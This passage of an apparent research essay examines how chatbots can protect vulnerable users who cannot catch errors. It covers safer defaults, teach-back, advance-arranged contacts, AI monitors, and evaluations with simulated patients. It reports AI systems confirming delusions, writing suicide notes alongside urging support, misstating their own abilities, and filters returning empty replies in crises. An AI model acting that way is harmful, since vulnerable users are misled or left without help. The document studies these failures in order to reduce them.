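Doctors notice how patients talk in ordinary appointments and look more closely when something seems wrong, rather than giving everyone a formal capacity test. Barstow and colleagues list triggers for this closer look, including a sudden change in mental state, refusing an obviously beneficial treatment, and quickly agreeing to a risky procedure without considering the dangers. The doctor then checks for language problems and reversible causes, such as an infection or a drug's side effects, before an interview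 and, if necessary, a formal test.

The usefulness of these tests depends largely on who is tested. A positive result on the Aid to Capacity Evaluation would mean only about a 20% chance of incapacity in a healthy older person, but it means a 75% chance in a patient on a medical ward. Using warning signs to decide whom to test helps for the same reason, because incapacity is more common among people who show them.

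Several of these triggers have equivalents in a chat. A user's messages may become incoherent over an evening, or a user may accept a drastic plan within seconds. Each of these signs is a reason to ask a question or slow down, though none proves that the user is impaired.

High stakes are easier to recognise than impairment because they are usually visible in the question. Software can't tell how tired the parent at three in the morning is, but it can tell that they are asking about a toddler's dose of paracetamol. It can treat that question with more care whoever is asking, without reading old conversations or guessing at anyone's health. This won't work for every danger, since a delusion can begin with a question about physics, so a developer would still need to watch for warning signs.

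How sure the software needs to be depends on what it does next. If missing a crisis is B times as bad as responding to one that isn't there, responding is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis is above 1/(1 + B). For a helpline banner, B might be 100, so a probability of 1% would be enough. The better classifiers in the table exceed that even at a base rate of 0.07%. Locking someone out of their account does far more harm when the flag is wrong, so B might be close to 1. The probability would then need to be at least about 50%, which again requires the ratio of 1,400.

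When doubt remains after a full evaluation, Barstow and colleagues advise doctors to decide in the patient's favour, so the patient keeps the right to choose. Chatbot users whose capacity is in doubt should likewise keep their access to the product. But on the medical wards in the earlier example, about 18% of the patients whose capacity doctors had not doubted would still lack it. A developer who protects only the users its software flags still relies on everyone else to catch errors, including the impaired users the software missed.

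## Designs that do not need the user to catch errors

A developer can protect users its software fails to identify as vulnerable by making the product safer for everyone, or by offering help that doesn't require a diagnosis. Clinical ethics suggests trying the least restrictive changes first. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must first consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. Developers should likewise try to improve the answers before restricting users.

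| Option | Effect on the oversight chain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Leave fewer errors to catch | Some useful answers |
| Support | Makes it easier to check and change course | Time, and sometimes dignity |
| Help arranged in advance | Brings in another person before the user acts | Privacy |
| Another overseer | Can take over all four steps | Money, privacy and independence |

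### Defaults that are safe for everyone

The least intrusive change is for a chatbot to say it doesn't know instead of guessing. The user then has no error to catch, but some of the answers the chatbot withholds would have been right.

Suppose that a right answer does b units of good and an uncaught wrong answer does s units of harm, while a refusal or a caught error does neither. If p is the probability that the answer is right and c is the catch rate, answering is worthwhile when:

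pb > (1 − p)(1 − c)s, or p > (1 − c)s/(b + (1 − c)s)

The table shows how sure the software would have to be before answering.

| Harm of an uncaught error | Users catch 80% | Users catch 10% | Users catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the good of a right answer | 17% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 times as great | 67% | 90% | 91% |
| 100 times as great | 95% | 99% | 99% |

A developer who assumes that users catch no errors withholds more answers than one who relies on calm users. At the highest stakes, the extra answers withheld are only those between 95% and 99% likely to be right. At low stakes that range is much wider, so relying on users to catch errors keeps the most answers available when errors matter least.

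Refusing can also cause harm, because a parent who gets no dose may guess one. Anthropic warns in its published guidance for Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". An assistant that refuses should therefore tell the parent where to get help, such as a pharmacist's phone line open at three in the morning.

The threshold also requires a usable estimate of p. A model's stated confidence may be useless for this, as it was in Pandey and colleagues' audit. Software could instead ask the model the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree.

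For a question like the dose, a developer can use the model only for the conversation and get the answer from a more reliable source. The model would collect the child's age and weight and the strength of the syrup, and an ordinary program would calculate the dose from a table that pharmacists have checked. If the program also blocked any dose above the maximum, a threefold error would never reach the screen. The parent could still enter 26 pounds as 26 kilograms, which would make a weight-based dose 2.2 times too high, but the program could flag that weight as unlikely for a two-year-old. The developer has to build and maintain such a program for each subject, and this design doesn't work for questions that a table can't answer, such as whether someone should leave a husband.

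A chatbot can also avoid confirming beliefs it has no evidence for, which matters most for people who won't doubt the confirmation. *Technological folie à deux* argues that people may be more at risk when a mental health condition affects how they update their beliefs or test them against reality. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, OpenAI now tells its models to avoid affirming delusions and to encourage users to seek support from professionals and people they know.

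The man who says a cartel is after him is a hard case for this default, because a journalist might truthfully write the same message. A chatbot could tell either of them that it can't know whether the threat is real, ask what has happened, and suggest telling someone they trust. This would take a minute of the journalist's time and wouldn't confirm the other man's belief.

Disagreeing with users can make a chatbot less pleasant. Anthropic had three of its late-2025 models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. The conversations were a broad selection and some may have needed no correction, so Opus didn't necessarily fail in the other 90%. Still,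 the results suggest that a chatbot that pushes back by default will seem less warm, and that users' ratings would encourage developers to reduce the pushback.

Chatbots should also describe their own abilities accurately. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. If OpenAI had done this successfully, ChatGPT would have told Allan Brooks at once that it couldn't send his report to anyone, and he could have contacted the company hours earlier. The change requires little effort and takes nothing away from users.

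### Supporting the user's own judgement

When the user still has to decide, the next option is to make the decision easier. A patient who only seems confused may benefit from slower explanations, less jargon and written information in a language they read well. A chatbot can offer the same help, which might let the accountant who couldn't apply the phrase "renal function" to herself find her own answer in the leaflet.

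Plain language mainly helps users with the third step of the chain, finding the error, and it helps most when the source they check is written in it. Using plain language in the chatbot's answer could make a mistake more convincing, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Clinicians also use teach-back. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in their own words, corrects any misunderstanding and asks again. This reveals more than asking "Do you understand?", because an embarrassed patient may say yes without understanding. Griffey, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested the method in a randomised trial, *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions*, with emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Patients who received teach-back understood more about their medication, self-care and follow-up appointments. But they didn't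 feel they had understood more, and they weren't more satisfied, so a developer who tested teach-back with a satisfaction survey would probably conclude that it didn't help. Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010) found a small improvement in *Enhancement of surgical informed consent by addition of repeat back*, in which patients repeated information back before an operation.

In both trials, clinicians gave advice that was presumably right. Teach-back tests whether the listener has understood the advice, so a parent told to give three times the correct dose would pass by repeating it accurately. It would be more useful against the other problem Bean and colleagues found, which is that people often drop a chatbot's correct suggestions. It could also expose a mistaken assumption if, for example, the parent mentions a stronger syrup than the one used to calculate the dose. The developer would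 need to compare the parent's words with the verified dose, since a model that made the original mistake might well approve it again.

Teach-back takes time, and some people may find it demeaning. The 67-year-old man who told Meng and colleagues that he was an adult would probably dislike repeating his instructions to a machine. A developer could reserve teach-back for high-risk advice and use it with everyone who asks for such advice, whether or not they seem impaired. If someone gets the answer wrong, the chatbot should explain again rather than lock them out.

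Delay makes sense for the woman with the resignation letter because her judgement is likely to return. If one in 50 people would withdraw such a letter by morning, holding every letter overnight is worthwhile if a regretted resignation is more than 50 times as bad as the wait. The same calculation would rule out delaying an answer about an overdose.

An AI agent that sends emails can impose a delay more easily than a chatbot that only drafts them, because the user of a chatbot can copy the letter and send it herself. Designers also have to decide who should be able to cancel the delay. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI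 Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can now override the principle about controlling an agent's side effects, although this may change little in practice. Users who are well need that freedom, but a delay that the woman at five in the morning can cancel with one click still depends on her self-control.

Limits on how long people use a chatbot are a less targeted kind of delay. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that a timer would interrupt many people who are doing fine and miss some who aren't.

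### Help arranged in advance

One answer to the problem of cancelling is to let people decide while they are well. In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient records which treatments they would accept or refuse in a future crisis, and can name someone to make decisions for them. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, applies a milder version of the idea to ChatGPT.

| | Psychiatric advance directive | Trusted Contact |
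|---|---|---|
| Who arranges it | A patient, while well | Any adult user who opts in |
| What it covers | Treatment in a future crisis | A serious risk of self-harm |
| What usually triggers it | A clinician's finding that the patient lacks capacity | A software alert that reviewers confirm |
| What the other person can do | Make decisions, if appointed | Check on the user |
| Whether the person can cancel it in a crisis | Depends on local law | Yes |

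Trusted Contact works in five steps:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
3. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
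4. Trained reviewers look at the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short email, text or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so.

The third step is probably the best part of the design, because it lets the user ask for help before anyone else acts. The feature also avoids any judgement about the user's capacity. It mainly affects the last step of the oversight chain, since a friend who phones may stop the user from acting on what they have read or come to believe.

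A friend can't easily help with the earlier steps, because the notification contains no transcript or details of the chat. This protects the user's privacy, and many people would never enrol without it. But unless the user tells them, a friend who phones won't know that the chatbot has just agreed that life can't improve. Trusted Contact also covers only self-harm, so a delusion like Brooks's wouldn't trigger it on its own.

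Either person can end the arrangement at any time. This respects what the user wants now, but a user who becomes paranoid could remove the friend they chose for exactly this situation. Some patients want a directive that binds them even if they object later. A company would need strong reasons to offer something similar, because the user might have removed the contact for a good reason, such as the contact being violent.

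Evidence about advance directives suggests that enrolment will be the biggest problem. In *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2006), Swanson, Swartz and colleagues randomly assigned 469 people with severe mental illness either to a session with someone who helped them prepare a directive or to written information and a referral. In the first group, 61% completed a directive or authorised someone to decide for them, compared with 3% in the second. An option in a settings menu seems more like the written information than the session.

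Preparing for a crisis can work. In *Interventions to Reduce Compulsory Psychiatric Admissions* (2016), de Jong, Kamperman and colleagues pooled four trials of advance statements and found that they reduced compulsory admissions by 23%. But those patients had clinicians who could act on their plans, so the result doesn't carry over to a text message. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact cites support from psychologists and general evidence that social connection protects against suicide, but gives no results for the feature itself.

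The feature also depends on a series of steps. Suppose that 10% of users at risk have enrolled, the software detects 80% of their crises, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and contacts see 80% of the messages and respond usefully to 80% of the ones they see. Someone would then help in under 5% of crises. Raising enrolment to 60% would increase this to 28%, while perfecting every other step would increase it only to 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer might help more users by asking every new user about a contact than by putting the same effort into the detector.

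Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm instead relies on trained strangers, whom the user can reach by phone, text or chat through a banner. Anthropic also intends Claude to stay supportive and keep encouraging the user to contact people. The user doesn't have to enrol, and the banner reveals nothing to their family, but they have to make contact themselves. Anthropic also has procedures for concerns raised by other people, which might help a relative who has seen the conversation.

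### Giving the job to someone else

The most complete replacement for user oversight is to have someone else review the answer before the user acts on it. For example, a pharmacist who approves each dose can doubt it, check it, find the error and stop the dose from being given. This is also the most expensive option, and it requires someone else to see the user's question.

A developer can't assume that a business building products on its model is monitoring conversations. Anthropic notes in its guidance for Claude that these businesses often don't do so in real time. A developer also can't assume that customer support will step in. Adler sympathises with OpenAI on this point, because many support staff aren't equipped to deal with a crisis and the company receives an enormous number of questions.

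Having carers or parents check a system's advice costs the developer less, and some of the families Meng and colleagues interviewed already did this. But a carer who reads everything can intrude on the user's privacy, and a teenager may have good reasons not to want a parent to know what they asked. OpenAI's Trusted Contact grew out of its alerts to parents, which cover signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account. The important difference is that Trusted Contact lets adults choose who is alerted.

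In supported decision-making, a supporter the user has chosen helps them gather information, think through the options and communicate a decision, but the user still decides. A chatbot could include a button that sends the supporter a difficult answer and the question that produced it. The user would control what the supporter sees, and the supporter could check the answer. A user who never doubts an answer wouldn't press the button, so the chatbot would need to suggest it for dangerous subjects.

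Only a second AI model can check every conversation at an affordable price. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that software could recognise the problem, but not that anyone was using the tools to stop it at the time. Flagging a message helps only if it leads to action, such as correcting the answer or starting a new conversation.

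The second model also has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose that half of a chatbot's wrong answers are arithmetic slips and the other half come from misleading web pages that both models have learned from. If the second model catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the other errors, it catches half of all the errors. Most of the errors it misses would come from the misleading pages, and a user's web search might confirm them.

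A checker should probably also read the conversation as an outsider. Anthropic ran tests in which its models had to treat an older model's replies as their own, and compared changing course then to steering a ship that is already moving. A model that judges only the latest claim, without having written fifty earlier messages of agreement, may disagree more readily.

### Reminding users that the chatbot is not human

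Lawmakers in New York and California have chosen a remedy that looks milder than any of these. They require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The reminders are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by reminding them that it can't feel anything. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute this reasoning in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people became strongly attached to a companion they knew was artificial.

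Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't prevent teenagers from feeling guilt, obligation, grief or distress. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people chatted with an AI about public policy. Afterwards, 98% of those shown no label knew they had been talking to an AI, compared with 99% of those shown one. Nearly 30% of the people shown no label remembered seeing one, so asking users whether they noticed a warning is a poor way to test it.

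Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment that lawmakers hoped to reduce. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or repeat what they say. A reminder may therefore encourage them to confide more, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that confiding in AI companions can increase dependence and attachment.

Reminding isolated users that a chatbot isn't human can also hurt them. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was already sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Another reminder would give this person no new information and might deepen the loneliness. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

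The paper warns of a possible harm but doesn't measure how often it happens. There is a reasonable case for reminders. Young children can't reliably tell AI from real people, according to a Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys cited in ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*. A customer may not know who is answering on a company's website. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* argues that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment, and that companion chatbots may need reminders during emotional exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm during those same exchanges. Both sides want the timing to depend on the conversation, and only experiments can show which side is right.

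A reminder's content may matter more than its frequency. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care during a crisis. A reminder such as "I can't call anyone for you, but this helpline can" gives them information they may not have and something to do. In the policy experiment, telling another group that the chatbot was intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive. "I am an AI" supports the first step of the oversight chain, but most adults already know it.

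### The dispute over paternalism

All these designs raise the question of when a developer may protect adults from their own choices. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have the same right as others to have the law recognise their decisions in all aspects of life. The Convention calls this right legal capacity, and it requires governments to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise it.

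In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) on Article 12, the committee that oversees the convention said that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, must never justify denying someone legal capacity. It rejected even functional tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act, arguing that authorities apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people and that the tests presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. It wanted governments to replace substitute decision-making with support. When nobody can find out what a person wants, those helping should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

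Some evidence supports the committee's complaint about accuracy. One review found that doctors' agreement about the capacity of patients with dementia was close to chance. A capacity test can also measure poor English, fear or little schooling instead of an inability to decide.

Many clinicians still think the committee went too far. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues argue that the committee's interpretation threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health, liberty and life. If doctors may never treat a person against their stated wishes, someone whose psychosis makes them refuse food or medicine could die of an illness that doctors know how to treat. On this view, a capacity test protects patients by letting doctors treat those who fail it and preventing doctors from overruling those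 who pass.

A company that restricts a chatbot doesn't remove anyone's legal capacity, so Article 12 doesn't directly settle the matter. The committee's reasoning would still count against barring people with a diagnosis or making users pass a test before they can ask about medicines. It would favour offering everyone plain language and supporters. It would also allow users to make mistakes, since the committee says disabled people have the same right as anyone else to take risks and make mistakes.

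Article 12 also requires safeguards to keep support for decisions free of undue influence and conflicts of interest, so it doesn't protect a chatbot's flattery. A company that profits when people keep chatting has such a conflict. A disability-rights advocate could therefore object equally to locking a paranoid man out of ChatGPT and to ChatGPT confirming his paranoia.

The clinicians' position would let the AI do more, such as decline to send a resignation letter during a user's apparent manic episode. But it comes with conditions that a chatbot company can rarely meet. A doctor examines the patient, judges one decision at one time and records the reasons, and the patient can challenge the result. Software that infers mania from typing offers none of these safeguards, so even people who defend capacity tests in hospitals have reason to distrust one that a company runs in secret.

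The two positions still conflict in emergencies. If a user with no trusted contact seems about to die, many clinicians would accept intervening without consent, while the committee's supporters would worry about what such powers could lead to. A developer can reduce the conflict by responding to the danger rather than the diagnosis, so that a disabled user gets the same emergency response as anyone else who sends the same message. People who think a competent adult may refuse any rescue would still object.

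Developers' policies tend to leave the decision with the user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the October 2026 Spec around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people that they are acting foolishly and then letting them go ahead.

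In its guidance, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to voice concerns while respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It treats flattery and fostering isolation as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. Relying on Claude is acceptable in ways that "a person would endorse on reflection". Claude can provide emotional support to someone who depends on it, but should show that it cares about their having other support too.

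Both companies appeal to what users would think on reflection. This works well for the angry email because its author can reflect tomorrow. It is harder to apply to someone with advanced dementia, who may never be able to reflect on the matter again, or to someone whose delusion would persist however long they reflected. Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the Spec offers limited help with such people. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a reviewer should treat it as a statement of intent and ask for evidence of what the models do.

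## Testing a product with the users least able to oversee it

Evidence of what a model does has to come from tests that include the users who can't correct it. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription. No doctor will check that customers have understood the label or should be taking the drug, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask the company to show that customers can manage by themselves.

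### How drug companies test their customers

Pharma Now, a trade publication, describes a sequence of three studies. The last column of the table suggests an equivalent for chatbots.

| Study | What it measures | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Whether people understand the label and can apply it to an invented case | Whether users understand the warnings and can pick out which sample answers need checking |
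| Self-selection | Whether people can tell if the drug is suitable for them | Whether users can tell when they shouldn't rely on the chatbot for their own question |
| Actual use | What people do with the drug in everyday life | How many wrong answers users catch in everyday life |

The first two studies test abilities that clinicians also assess. Label comprehension is close to understanding, and self-selection is close to appreciation because people have to apply the label to their own health. The chatbot version of an actual use study would measure every step of oversight.

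The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends questions that make people use the label, such as how many teaspoons to give an eight-year-old boy who weighs 52 pounds. Before the study, the company sets a target for the share of people who must understand each major message. The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share, the range of plausible true values, is above the target.

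If the target is 90% and 190 of 200 people (95%) answer correctly, the confidence interval starts at about 91%, which meets the target. If 38 of 40 people with low literacy answer correctly, their score is also 95%, but the interval starts at about 83%, so the company hasn't shown that this group understands the label. The FDA therefore wants companies to recruit enough participants with low literacy to examine their results separately. It also wants companies to give participants a reading test, because years of schooling are a poor guide to literacy.

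In a self-selection study, the company may deliberately recruit people who should not take the drug. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) gives the example of a drug that is unsafe for people with diabetes. The company can define success as the share of people with diabetes who decide against taking it, so correct decisions by everyone else can't improve the score. A chatbot developer could recruit parents who need to know a medicine dose and count how many realise they should get that information from a source other than the chatbot.

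The FDA warns that neither study predicts what people will do. Opill, the first contraceptive pill sold without a prescription in the United States, shows why the warning is needed. In *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, at least 90% of participants understood 16 of the label's 19 secondary messages. The FDA (2023) was concerned about people with cancers that the pill's hormone can affect, and about adolescents and people with limited literacy. *Evaluation of consumer self-selection* (Sober, Bradford and colleagues) describes a separate self-selection study for people with a history of breast cancer.

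The actual use study went less well. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR) told the FDA's advisers that about a third of participants had reported improbable doses, and that two thirds of those had reported taking over 20% more doses than they were supplied. NCHR also objected that the study included only 49 girls under 15, and that younger adolescents had understood some key messages poorly.

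The FDA approved Opill anyway in 2023, but it now expects companies to test their self-reporting methods before such a study begins, according to Citeline's *After 'Most Difficult Part' Of Opill Decision, FDA Expects Pre-Study Tests*. Anyone measuring user oversight should do the same. If people misreport how many pills they have taken, they may also misreport how often they check a chatbot's answers, so a recording of what they did is better evidence.

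A drug industry trade association has complained that the FDA's expectations under this system are unclear, unpredictable and too burdensome, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. AI developers could fairly add that a chatbot may change every few weeks, while a pill stays the same for years. But unlike the makers of most drugs, they can change the product until its answers are safe even when nobody checks them.

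### Simulated patients

Researchers usually have one AI model play a person in distress and talk to the chatbot, and another model then scores the chatbot's replies. The simulated person can accept every false claim without being harmed.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives baseline scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after an October 2025 update. Each score is the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's rules.

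| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. This also makes the improvement look larger, because a model will do badly on a collection of its own failures. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about self-harm. These are still large improvements, but much smaller than the one in the first row of the table.

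Newer models have improved further. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the 157 simulated users were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail with the public either. But with rates ranging from 2% to 36%, the choice of model matters a lot to someone who won't question the reply.

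Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note. Axios (2026) reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the note. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass that reply.

### When the simulated user wants agreement

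In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested whether chatbots make particular conditions worse, using 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A model played users who had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and wanted one of six things, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. The model also had instructions to draw out unsafe replies.

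Another model scored the chatbots from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were worst for users with psychosis and mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly safer replies. A developer who tests only with healthy users will therefore underestimate the error rate for users with these disorders.

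The researchers then took the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation and made the user's message just before it calmer. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. Calm users therefore partly protect themselves by how they write, even before they check a reply. A person in a manic episode loses both this protection and the ability to check. In a second experiment, replacing the concerning reply with a safer one made the chatbot's later replies safer for at least five more exchanges.

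Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02 (lower is better). But Claude models had also played the users and scored the replies. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worsened to 1.9. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the other eight chatbots, so the exact gap is uncertain. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok.

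### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A reply can be harmless and still not help someone in danger. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 25 models.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and, for each one, a list of what a good final reply should do. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user never corrected the chatbot. The table shows how much of each part of the lists the models satisfied, with more weight on the items that clinicians thought most important.

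| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were best at leaving things out and worst at taking action. The disclaimer score is the least worrying, partly because the software that drafted the lists put a disclaimer in every one, and partly because disclaimers do little for users.

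In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards getting help that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. The other 5.5% offered none, which implies a rate of about 2% across all the conversations with a recognised crisis. Users in this kind of conversation are the least likely to look for help unprompted.

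Some systems fail by not replying. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would count every empty reply as a success.

The experiment also bears on using a second AI model as the overseer. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply next to one that did what theirs had left out. In cases that made up 85% of the missed score, the model could tell which reply met the clinicians' requirement when it was given the wording of that requirement. Without the wording, it didn't judge that reply to be better. An AI overseer therefore probably needs specific written requirements, because its general sense of a good reply may match that of the model it is checking.

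Longer replies tended to score higher. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words, compared with a median of 320 across all models. Adjusting for length moved it from first to seventh, although part of that length came from useful additions such as crisis lines. No real person had to read these replies, and 747 words is a lot to take in during a crisis.

### Where simulations mislead

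Simulated patients may not behave like real ones. The 27 clinicians who judged Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated exchanges considered 80% at least broadly plausible. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the simulated users showed their assigned levels of suicide risk and openness. A simulated user who is meant to hide suicidal thoughts but mentions them plainly makes the test too easy. Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations.

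Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a good reply. In OpenAI's review of more than 1,800 replies, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If p is the observed agreement and q the agreement expected by chance, the usual correction, called kappa, is:

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If clinicians approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and OpenAI's figures would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and the kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair.

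Agreement depends heavily on the question. The measures in this table differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Five kinds of safe or unsafe behaviour, using a detailed form | 0.77, corrected for chance |
| Rein and colleagues | Whether the final reply met a written requirement | 0.64, corrected for chance |
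| Weilnhammer and colleagues | How concerning a single exchange was | Correlation of 0.41 |
| Rein and colleagues | The safety of each reply in a conversation | About 0.03, corrected for chance |

The first row is encouraging because it improves on the results from an early version of the same test. *VERA-MH Concept Paper (2025)* reports that clinicians rated safety inconsistently in that version, and that the automated judge was more lenient than they were. Training and precise questions probably helped. Still, nobody can credibly claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 if experts disagree about one reply in four. A safety argument should therefore rest on failures that nearly all clinicians would recognise, such as confirming a delusion or explaining a method of suicide.

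Long conversations go wrong in ways that short tests miss. Even if each reply had only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 40 replies would have about a 4% chance of containing a harmful one. The chance per reply also seems to rise: in Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers pushed a small Google model to misbehave. The testers recorded a violation in 18, most often sycophancy. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a set of long, difficult conversations, which could still mean that almost one in 20 went wrong.

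*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real chatbot conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and had newer models reply to each user message in place of the original chatbot. Every newer model did better than the original chatbots on delusions and sycophancy, but none was free of problems, and GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it could see more of the earlier conversation.

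GPT-4o also did much better in this test than in the transcripts, although it had written most of the original replies. Moore and colleagues expected some improvement because they had chosen conversations that went badly. But the original app may also have had memory and hidden instructions that the test lacked. If so, the test makes chatbots look safer than they are. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)*, researchers almost never test the apps that people use. Transluce compared the apps with the versions sold to software developers and found that, apart from their helpline banners, the apps were not generally safer.

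### Testing people in crisis

Tests with real people would settle some of these questions, but the people whose results matter most may be unable to give valid consent. Someone in a psychotic episode might sign a consent form because a chatbot told them to. Even with valid consent, researchers could hardly justify showing them harmful replies.

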